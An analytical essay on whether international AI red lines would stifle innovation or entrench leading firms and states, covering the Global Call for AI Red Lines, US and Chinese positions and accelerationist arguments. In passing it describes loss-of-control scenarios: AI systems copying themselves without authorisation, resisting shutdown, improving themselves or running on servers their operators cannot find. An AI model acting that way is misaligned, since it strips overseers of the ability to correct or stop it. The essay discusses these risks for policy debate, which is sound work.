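# Objections that international AI red lines hobble innovation or entrench incumbent powers

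## What international AI red lines are and what the objections claim

International AI red lines are proposed bans on a short list of AI uses, behaviors and capabilities. Every state would accept them, and they would hold without exception. Supporters want to prevent the gravest dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons or a system that nobody can switch off. Some critics expect the bans to stop useful research and products, while others expect them to protect the companies and countries that already lead in AI.

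Much of the argument is about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. A rule written for "frontier models" therefore covers different systems each year unless its drafters fix a threshold. Many of the proposals are motivated by fear of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. A program that keeps running on servers its operators cannot find would qualify, even if it had no malicious intent.

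### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

The best-known statement of the idea is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), an open appeal to governments with a long Q&A attached. It defines red lines as internationally agreed prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. This definition separates uses from behaviours, and it helps to treat capabilities as a third category.

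A use line limits what people may do with an AI system. The standard example is a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The software might be able to issue the order, but the rule forbids governments from letting it. Supporters of the Call make the same point about surveillance in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the AI policy site of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies (the views are the authors' own). Under a ban on AI mass surveillance in public spaces, a system may still be technically able to watch a street, but deploying it to do so would break the rule.

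A behaviour line limits what an AI system does, whoever is giving the instructions. One example is a ban on a system copying itself to other computers without authorisation. The explainer compares such lines with the safeguards against reactor meltdowns. Engineers have to build the constraint in, it has to hold when users try to trick the system, and the developer has to show all this with high confidence before release. The explainer acknowledges that developers probably cannot show it today for many systems based on large language models.

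A capability line applies earlier. It forbids building or releasing a system that is able to do something, whether or not the system ever does it. Supporters usually file these under behaviour, but the two come apart once someone has to apply them. Take self-replication again. Under a behaviour line, a company may own a model that could copy itself, so long as the model doesn't. Under a capability line, the company is in breach once it has built a model with that ability, even if the model never leaves the laboratory. The Global Call's own example is of this stricter sort: it would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. (The wording leaves open whether a human must authorise the copying or the building of the system. On the latter reading a government could license one.)

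In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human direction, and those build better ones in turn. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that this had come much closer in recent months, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

How a developer releases a model also matters for a capability red line. Many companies give customers access to models that run on the company's own servers, where the company can switch them off. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall these models once people have copies.

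### The Global Call and its examples

Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the Call. They launched it on 22 September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly's 80th session, with signatures from more than 200 prominent individuals and 50 organisations. More than 300 individuals and 90 organisations have now signed. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoğlu, and former presidents of Ireland and Colombia. Some work for companies that the red lines would bind, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Chinese signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the AI developer Z.ai.

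The appeal itself makes one request, that governments reach an international agreement on red lines, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers do not endorse any particular line and leave the wording to scientists and diplomats, but they give ten examples, six under uses and four under behaviours. The right-hand column below sorts the examples by what their wording would forbid, which does not always match the heading they are listed under.

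| Subject | What the example would prohibit | Kind, by its wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Delegating launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | Use |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and accountability | Use |
| Surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use |
| Impersonation | Systems that deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human | Use, close to behaviour |
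| Children | Generating sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative interactions with minors | Use, close to behaviour |
| Mass persuasion | Deploying systems more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations | Use, with a capability threshold |
| Cyberattack | Uncontrolled release of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure | Capability, at release |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that facilitate the development of such weapons | Behaviour or capability, at deployment |
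| Self-replication | Developing or deploying systems capable of copying or significantly improving themselves without authorisation | Capability, from development on |
| Termination | Developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of them | Capability, from development on |

To enforce the red lines, the organisers envisage a treaty that would set the rules and national authorities that would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would check compliance.

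### Where the deadline stands

As of 5 December 2026, with less than four weeks left in the year, governments have not concluded the agreement that the Call asked for. On the same page, the organisers also describe a more modest outcome for the year, in which either the General Assembly would take up a resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states would issue a ministerial statement that opens talks on a binding treaty. What governments have produced this autumn falls short of that too.

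The nearest thing to international AI red lines came on 22 September, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Crossing a threshold would therefore trigger a meeting rather than a ban. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

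On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) stresses the urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, and commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the text sets no shared risk limits. CeSIA, which helps to run the Global Call, complained that the declaration is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

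The General Assembly may still adopt a text on AI this month. In late November its Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, and the plenary will consider it in December, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Kommersant reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47. The draft backs the UN as a forum for talks on civilian AI only, according to EconoTimes, which excludes nuclear command and autonomous weapons. The United States and the European Union objected to the draft, and it is hardly the resolution the Call's organisers hoped for.

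Officials who want international rules are meanwhile working to later deadlines. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in late November for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 group of the largest economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. Some requests are also smaller and would not require governments to prohibit anything. On 5 December the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Blaise Metreweli, proposed that Western countries and China agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, and testing and evaluation, according to Pearl (2026), in *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI 'Crisis Hotlines' With China*.

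### The innovation objection

Written out as premises, the argument that red lines would hobble innovation runs like this:

1. The lines forbid some valuable work outright, or deter people from valuable work that lies close to them.
2. The loss is large.
3. The loss falls on countries that keep to the lines while rivals pull ahead, or on later generations who get the benefits of AI late or never.

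A red line can hobble innovation by forbidding work or, less directly, by deterring it. A ban on systems that can significantly improve themselves also rules out whatever good those systems would have done. How much a line deters permitted work depends on how well it is drafted. *AI governance through global red lines* describes a line as two boundaries, one marking what is clearly acceptable and the other what is clearly not, with a grey area between them that experts gradually narrow. Its hard case is a ban on "power-seeking" by AI systems. A system might acquire more computing power simply because a harmless task needs it, and it is difficult to write a test that distinguishes this from dangerous power-seeking. A company that has to prove compliance in advance might well drop a product in the grey area, even though no rule forbids it.

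The claim that red lines would cause a large loss depends on how much AI would otherwise contribute to medicine, science and economic growth, and how soon. Objectors disagree more about who would bear that loss. The American version of the objection focuses on the United States' lead over China. President Trump, who has dismissed international guardrails for AI, treats that lead as a national priority. Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, are concerned about later generations.

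Even if all the premises are granted, it follows that states should refuse the red lines only if the loss would be greater than the harm the lines would prevent. An objector can reach that conclusion by rating the benefits of AI very high or by rating the danger low, and these two positions need different replies.

### The entrenchment objection

The other argument is about who ends up where. An incumbent is a company or state that already leads when a rule takes effect, and a latecomer state is one without frontier AI developers of its own. The premises are these:

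1. A red line with the same wording for everyone binds those behind more than those ahead.
2. The gap between them then lasts.

The claim about unequal burdens assumes that a ceiling on capability barely restricts a company that is already close to it. The claim about duration assumes that red lines last longer than ordinary regulations. A start-up or a developing country may hope to outlast a regulation, but not a prohibition without exceptions under a treaty with inspectors, so a lead that competition might have eroded becomes permanent. This conclusion also requires the premise that a lasting gap is bad enough to outweigh the protection latecomers would get from the red line.

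The argument that red lines entrench incumbents has a corporate and a national version. The corporate version is that red lines would favor a few large laboratories over small firms and open-weight developers. The national version is that they would disadvantage countries that would have to buy or borrow AI from the states that kept it.

Diplomats have voiced the worry about entrenching powerful countries, but in relation to AI governance in general rather than red lines. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy permanent representative to the UN, said that supporters of the Russian draft wanted to build their digital future without certain countries and corporations dictating to them, Kommersant reported. The General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said more mildly in September that AI governance "must prevent a new divide" and attend to the needs of developing countries. Xinhua's *UN General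 Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that Rahman was speaking at the close of a debate in which 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with five four years earlier. The leaders who signed the September call for control of frontier models also said that AI should not deepen the divide over who benefits from it, Stanciuc reported.

### Where the two objections conflict

Critics sometimes raise both objections together, and both could be true of the same rule. A rule that slowed the leading companies a little and everyone behind them a lot would slow AI progress overall and widen the leaders' advantage.

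Applied to countries, though, the objections make opposite predictions, one that red lines would hold the leader back and the other that they would entrench its lead. Suppose that states agreed to build nothing more capable than the best systems now running. The leading states would have to stop at once, while the others could continue until they caught up. An American official worried about China would object to this, but a minister in a latecomer state might welcome it. Voluntary restraint would also give followers time to catch up if only the leading companies slowed down. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) presents experts' assessments of commitments made in September 2026 by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

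Suppose a red line is set below what the leaders' systems can already do, and the leaders may keep those systems. Followers would have to stop before catching up, so it is hard to argue that the line threatens the leaders' position. A critic can claim that a given red line would make the United States lose its lead over China, or that it would make that lead permanent, but not both.

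## The American argument that red lines would cost the lead over China

American officials say that AI rules would make the United States lose its lead over China, but they have rarely said this about red lines specifically. In speeches, they attack "excessive regulation" and "global governance", which cover far more than a short list of prohibitions. President Trump made the broader argument on 21 May 2026, when he called off the signing of an order on AI oversight. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

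To work against red lines, the argument needs three premises:

1. Rules slow down AI development in the United States.
2. The same rules slow China less, or not at all.
3. Losing the lead would do the United States great harm.

All three might hold for a law that Congress passes on its own, but it is much less obvious that they hold for an international red line, which would also bind China.

### Vance in Paris

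US Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, seven months before the Global Call, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He mostly cited investment as evidence. He said the world would spend around $700 billion on AI in 2028, probably more than half of it in the United States, and credited the country's open regulatory environment. He also said that small firms face endless compliance costs under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, and that some have blocked European users.

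This is weak evidence against red lines. The GDPR applies to almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data, whereas a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would apply to a handful of governments. The investment figure doesn't isolate the effect of regulation either, since the United States also has more capital to invest than any other country.

Vance said that the United States led in AI and that the administration planned to keep it that way. He described the threat as coming from "authoritarian regimes" and did not name China. He said such regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance and to spread propaganda abroad, but he did not explain how Western regulation would help them. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, made that argument in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, an admiring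 commentary on the speech. It argues that if layers of regulation ruin Western technology companies, autocratic governments will fill the void, and pluralism and free speech will suffer along with American profits.

Vance also said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and that the people who demand regulation most aggressively are often those already ahead in the market. He argued that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whom the rules are for. In *Emergency blog post*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage says he is reading between the lines, but he took Vance to mean that safety regulation, if there is any, should be very light.

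Vance's suspicion was about companies. Among countries, the United States is the incumbent, and he wants it to stay that way. A government can consistently want competition at home and dominance abroad, but a minister from a latecomer country could ask Washington the question Vance raised about companies.

The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Sixty countries signed it, including China, France and India, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Little about red lines can be inferred from the refusals, because the text was a list of aspirations, such as widening access to AI and making its development transparent, safe, secure and trustworthy. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the British government disagreed with. The government said that the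 declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security. It denied following the Americans. The United States gave no reasons, though Vance's speech suggests that the Americans disliked the whole enterprise. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, concluded that the two countries had apparently refused for contrary reasons.

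### Kratsios at the United Nations and in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Global Call was two days old, and Bengio had just told the same meeting about it. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine transcript of the meeting, includes Kratsios's reasons. He argued that overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes AI more likely to serve "tyranny and conquest". He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress.

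The American case depends heavily on that last remark. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, links the administration's stance on global governance to its doubt that AI poses any risk large enough to merit global rules. If Kratsios is right about the risk, even a small loss of the American lead is reason enough to refuse red lines, but if he is wrong, that loss has to be weighed against the benefits of red lines, and nothing in his speech helps with that.

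Kratsios said that improper use of AI by states could erode deterrence and destabilise relations between countries, and that American national-security systems should meet the standards of American law. But he objected to leaving decisions about these risks to bureaucracies, and put his trust in sovereign nations and the "prudence and cooperation of statesmen". On that view, a deal between two presidents is acceptable, but a treaty with a UN inspectorate is not.

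Kratsios repeated the message at the AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, shortly before leaders were due to issue a joint statement. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), adding that the administration had said so many times. As an alternative, he invited countries to build on American chips, models and software through an export programme, with new sources of finance to help them pay, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He advised them not to aim for full self-sufficiency, and the same document describes "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's own people.

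The lead that the administration wants to protect consists of having more capable models than China and having the rest of the world run on American technology. According to the CSIS analysis, a July 2025 presidential order on AI exports aims at the second of these. A red line could damage that second part even if it never slowed a laboratory. If American companies stopped selling a type of surveillance system because of a treaty and Chinese companies kept selling it, the United States would lose customers even though its models were as good as before.

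### The cancelled order and the weaker one

After arguing against other people's rules for most of 2025, the administration nearly adopted one of its own in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had proved very good at finding security flaws in software. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about it. Officials drafted an executive order under which the government would test powerful new models before release, but Trump cancelled the signing a few hours before the ceremony.

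Trump signed a slimmer version of the order on 2 June. It sets up a voluntary programme in which the government tests models thirty days before their release, down from ninety in the draft, according to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026). Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington.

The draft would not have stopped anyone from building anything. If Trump thought that a ninety-day wait threatened the lead, he would presumably object more strongly to a ban on building systems with certain capabilities. Yet less than two weeks later he accepted a thirty-day wait, so he objected only to the amount of oversight in the order. His administration's day-to-day position is closer to what Vance told reporters that same week in May: the president wants to win the race, officials also want to protect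 people, and they are trying to balance safety against innovation.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who has worked for a Senate committee, gave Binkley and O'Brien a more careful version of Trump's worry. Booth called testing the most capable models before release a reasonable idea, but said that it might greatly reduce innovation and speed. Her concern is scrutiny that takes too long, so the question is how many months a given rule adds to development. One can at least look for that delay in the record of a country that has tried the rule.

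### What happened when China regulated

The day after Trump signed the June order, Sheehan published a commentary whose main point is that China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time.

The Chinese government introduced rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and then on deepfakes. Its most important AI regulation, issued in 2023, covers generative AI. Companies must register their models with the government and test them before releasing them to the public. They ask each model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, such as incitement to subvert state power, and it must answer at least 90 percent "correctly". Companies must screen their training data in a similar way. The main purpose is censorship, although later rules also cover the labelling of AI-generated content, psychological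 harm to users and job losses.

At first the rules did slow companies down. Some waited several months for approval. Others gave up on generative AI because of the requirements and moved to industrial applications. The best Chinese models were already far behind American ones when the regulation took effect in mid-2023, and the gap looked likely to grow, but Chinese companies began to produce models that matched American ones closely enough to compete on capability and beat them on efficiency. In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek caused American technology shares to lose hundreds of billions of dollars in value.

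Sheehan attributes the catch-up to China's supply of top researchers and the engineering resources of companies like Alibaba, and says outright that regulation did not cause it. He thinks policy matters far less than talent, capital and computing power. The same factors have since helped American companies regain some of their advantage. He doesn't want Washington to copy Beijing, but he credits China's regulators with issuing narrow rules quickly, revising them often, and learning about the technology by meeting the companies for years.

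This is good evidence against the simple claim that a country which regulates AI falls behind, but it is weaker evidence about red lines. Nobody knows whether China would have caught up sooner without regulating. The several months' wait and the companies that left the field are real losses of the kind Booth had in mind. A company that is catching up also knows roughly what can be built, because someone else has built it, so it may be able to absorb a delay that would make a leader lose its place.

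The biggest difference is that the Chinese rules require tests before public release, mainly of what a model says. A company could train as powerful a system as it liked and use it internally while waiting for permission. A capability line that applied from development on would forbid the training itself, and we can't infer from Sheehan's evidence how much that would slow a country down. The evidence is more relevant to the May draft order, which was also a testing rule and a lighter one. The Chinese experience makes Trump's stated reason for cancelling that order look weak.

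### One country's rule and a rule for both

Opponents of American AI regulation usually have domestic rules in mind when they invoke China. A domestic rule doesn't bind China, so they don't need to argue that it slows China less. But if both countries sign a treaty that sets a red line and comply with it, the United States gives up nothing that China keeps.

How much this helps depends on the kind of red line, and some simple arithmetic makes the differences clear. Assume that China is six months behind and that both countries otherwise improve their models at the same speed. (The six months are only for illustration.)

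| Rule | If only the United States keeps it | If both keep it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | The lead in models stays at six months | The lead stays at six months |
| Ninety days of testing before each release | The lead in released models falls to about three months and stays there | The lead stays at six months |
| Nothing more capable than today's best American model | The lead is gone after six months, and then China pulls further ahead every month | The lead is gone after six months, and then the two are level |

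The testing rule causes a single three-month delay, rather than one for every model, because a laboratory can train its next system while the government examines the last one. The American argument is strongest against the ceiling, because if only one side respects it, the damage to that side grows for as long as the rule lasts.

Even if China complies perfectly, the United States would lose its lead under a general ceiling. Because the ceiling also binds China, though, China could catch up but not pull ahead. An American who mainly fears being overtaken should find a reliable ceiling tolerable, but one who thinks safety depends on being ahead will not.

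Few of the Global Call's examples are general ceilings, though. Most forbid particular properties, such as a system copying itself without authorisation or resisting shutdown. If both countries leave those properties out, they can still compete over everything else, and the United States keeps its lead unless a forbidden property is itself a source of progress. Self-improvement probably is, because a system that can significantly improve itself would speed up all of its owner's other work on AI. A ban on it would therefore affect the lead more like the ceiling in the table than like the ban on nuclear launch authority.

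### Whether China would comply

All of this assumes that China keeps its word. American officials have not set out a detailed case that it wouldn't. Vance came closest in Paris, when he accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and told other governments that partnering with such regimes is never worthwhile in the long term.

There is a stronger version of his doubt. A country that secretly breaks a capability line while its rival obeys gets the whole benefit in the left-hand column of the table, and it has a fair chance of hiding the violation. Training a forbidden model looks from outside much like training a permitted one, and it need not happen on the cheater's own territory. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI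 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Inspectors checking Chinese compliance would have to inspect those data centres too. If the forbidden system is as powerful as supporters of red lines fear, discovering it a year late may be no use.

Supporters accept much of this argument. Bengio told the Security Council that countries may not trust each other, so AI agreements have to be verifiable, which requires advances in verification technology like those made for nuclear weapons. He said this work was still under way in both software and hardware.

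Chinese leaders' public statements are favourable, but they prove little. Ma Zhaoxu, the executive vice foreign minister, spoke immediately before Kratsios at the Security Council. Ma said AI should remain under human control, called for the prevention of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention, and supported a central role for the UN. He also attacked decoupling and "high fences", meaning measures like the American restrictions on chips. If China would agree to a treaty only if those restrictions ended, the United States would have to give up one of the main things that keep it ahead. Like the United States, China did not join the September 2026 call for mandatory testing of frontier models.

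The American position also has a problem, because a government that fears Chinese cheating should want inspections, and Kratsios has rejected the international bodies that would most naturally carry them out. The fear of cheating is a poor reason to refuse a treaty if Washington also refuses the means of detecting it. Washington could reply that the two countries should inspect each other directly, and Kratsios's remarks about statesmen leave room for that.

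The American lead could make an agreement safer. A rival that starts six months behind would have to spend those months reaching the agreed limit before it could gain anything by cheating. During that time the United States could build up its inspections, and if it found a secret programme, it could resume its own work while still ahead. Once the two countries are level, there is no longer any margin for late detection. On this reasoning, a country worried about compliance should prefer to negotiate while it is ahead. The administration has drawn roughly the opposite conclusion from the American lead.

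### What the lead is worth

American officials treat the harm from losing the lead as obvious, but they don't always mean the same harm. Vance describes authoritarian regimes as a threat to national security. Bessent said in November that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. The export programme is about markets and influence. These harms differ greatly in size, and a country might reasonably take risks to avoid a military disadvantage that it would not take to sell more cloud computing.

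The security argument is serious. If AI finds software flaws as well as the bankers heard in April, the side with the better model can repair its own systems before the other side finds their flaws. A lead of a few months might matter a lot for security, and it would matter more as the models improved.

The argument is much weaker when the danger is loss of control. Bengio warned the Council of a point at which AI operates irreversibly outside anyone's control and puts all of humanity at risk. Building such a system first would not protect a country from it. A lead might still be useful if the leader uses it to be cautious, because a developer with no close rival has time to stop and test. This is probably the best reason for someone who takes the danger seriously to care about the American lead. But the leader has to be willing to give up some of that lead. Trump refused to give up ninety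 days in May, and agreed to thirty in June if the companies volunteered.

### The understanding on military AI

When Trump met Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September 2026, the two leaders jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity for the first time. Trump had posted beforehand that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he would stand by his opposition to guardrails. Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control at all times. Judging by their words alone, Trump was the obstacle to guardrails.

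Eight weeks later, on 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "SI" (for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term) should not be autonomous in major military actions. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip. By 28 November neither government had explained how the arrangement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

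This is a use line, or the beginnings of one, and it is close to two of the Global Call's examples, those on nuclear command and autonomous weapons. But its wording is very loose. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations. Most of what armies would want AI for, such as a drone that picks its own target in a small engagement, is covered by the first phrase but not the second. "Involved" could mean that an officer makes the decision or that an officer watches a screen.

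Asked how this fitted with the race for AI supremacy, Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the race would not affect it. His remark partly supports the case for red lines. The administration totally rejects global governance, yet it has agreed with its chief rival to a limit on what AI may do. The Commerce Department tightened the chip restrictions that same week, so rivalry evidently does not rule out every shared prohibition. Doubts about compliance did not prevent the deal either, although nobody has announced any way of checking it.

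That last fact has two possible explanations. The Americans may trust China more than their speeches suggest, but more likely they think they lose little by keeping to this line even if China breaks it. A president has good reasons to keep a human in charge of major attacks whatever China does, since a machine's mistake could start a war that neither country wants. A promise to do what a country would do anyway needs little verification. This could change if automated forces reacted so much faster than supervised ones that keeping a human involved meant losing battles. Competition would then strongly influence military decisions, and an unverified understanding might not last.

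The November deal is therefore weak evidence that Washington would accept a red line on AI capabilities. The gains from cheating on such a line are larger, and it would restrict the laboratories whose lead Bessent was defending in the same interview. But his reasoning could apply to more than military decisions. Neither government gains an advantage from an AI system it cannot switch off, so a ban on building one has about as little to do with competition as a ban on automated war. It would be far harder to make that case for a ban on self-improving systems. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

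## The accelerationist argument against prohibiting AI capabilities

Accelerationists would object to AI red lines even if China obeyed them, because they think faster technological progress is good for people everywhere. They would consider a treaty that every state obeyed worse than an American law with the same prohibitions, because the treaty would also stop other countries from building what it forbade.

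The movement's best-known text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Andreessen argues that population, natural resources and technology are the only sources of growth. He says rich societies are losing population and natural resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going. He expects AI to contribute more than other inventions because it is a "universal problem solver".

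One paragraph of the manifesto is about American strength, and the rest of the argument does not depend on it. Other accelerationists also hold both views. David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, thinks regulation would delay the benefits of AI and make the United States fall behind China, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2026 that the West must lead in AI so that AI fits its values, according to La Prensa's *Milei, sobre la IA* (2026). But he also argued against state control on grounds that would apply even without rival powers.

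"Permissionless innovation" is a related but milder position than accelerationism. Under this principle, people may try out new technology by default, and anyone who wants to stop them has to show serious harm. That allows for a red line if its supporters can show such harm. Andreessen leaves much less room for one, because he wants to discard the Precautionary Principle, under which governments should act against a serious danger before they are certain of it. He also counts "existential risk" among the names of a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology.

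### The cost of delay

"We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," Andreessen writes, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value. If that holds for AI, most of the economic loss from a ban or delay would fall on the public, and the losses that affected companies complain about would be a small fraction of the total.

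A columnist in Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI might end. The first question misses the point, because a ban can delay cures even if nobody wants it to. If self-improving systems would have found a treatment sooner, patients will die in the meantime because those systems were forbidden. The second question is better, and some arithmetic shows what depends on the answer.

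Suppose that a red line delays AI medicine by a year, costing a million lives, but lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. With eight billion people alive, the lower risk saves eight million lives on average, compared with the million lost to the delay. The red line would break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.0125 percentage points. The numbers here and in the table are invented, except for the world's population of about eight billion and the roughly 60 million people who die each year.

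| Invented case | Lives lost to the delay | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One year's delay to medicine that saves a million lives a year | 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| Ten years' delay to the same medicine | 10 million | 1 in 800 |
| One year's delay to AI that would prevent every death | 60 million | 1 in 133 |
| One year's delay to the medicine, if catastrophe also costs 80 billion future lives | 1 million | 1 in 88,000 |

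This reply to the accelerationists depends on how likely catastrophe is, because a red line cannot remove more risk than there is. Even if they agree on all the arithmetic, someone who puts the danger at 1 in 100,000 should reject the red line in every row of the table, while someone who puts it at several percent will accept it in most rows, provided that it works.

The relevant risk is also the total risk, not just the risk from AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could reduce other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it prolongs people's exposure to them. It concludes that delay tends to help if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined, and tends to hurt if it is low. When the danger begins seems to matter less. *The Returns to Science in the Presence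 of Technological Risk* (2023), which models scientific progress in general, finds that if the dangerous period starts in fifteen years rather than next year, the rate of peril worth accepting is only about 17 percent higher.

The most careful defence of haste comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is better known for warning about superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will otherwise die of something, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. His simplest model compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence, and launching comes out ahead at up to a 97 percent chance of catastrophe. (For this to work, success has to make people's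 remaining lives more than thirty times longer.)

That figure comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. If the choice is between now and next year, the length of the lives roughly cancels out, because the people who die waiting lose the same centuries that everybody would lose in a catastrophe. A year's wait is then worthwhile if it makes the launch safer by about three quarters of a percentage point, as the table's third row shows. So it matters a great deal whether a red line postpones superintelligence or rules it out. A ban on systems that nobody can shut down postpones superintelligence only if engineers work out how to build powerful systems that people can shut down. If they never do, the ban is permanent and, on Bostrom's premises, very harmful.

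Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. This advice is compatible with a red line on deploying dangerous systems, but not with one that stops their development. In the introduction to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left out the perspective that aims to minimise existential risk, which would add considerations like the future lives in the table's last row. He has also said that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. These caveats did not satisfy Häggström, who in *Full Speed Ahead* reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

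Even if some risk is worth taking, the people who run AI companies may take too much. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* concludes that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to run greater risks. An elderly billionaire who hopes that AI will cure ageing, for example, has little reason to wait for the sake of people not yet born. So an accelerationist who accepts Bostrom's reasoning still needs to explain why companies should decide when to launch.

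### Capabilities whose value nobody can foresee

Andreessen also relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem". The information an economy needs is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, so a central planner cannot collect it. Markets, which Andreessen calls a "discovery machine", find it by trial and error. Applied to red lines, the argument is that diplomats would have to forbid capabilities before anyone had discovered their uses. Milei made a similar point about scale when he said that AI could multiply productivity by orders of magnitude we do not yet understand, according to Política Argentina's *Milei desafió las regulaciones sobre IA* (2026).

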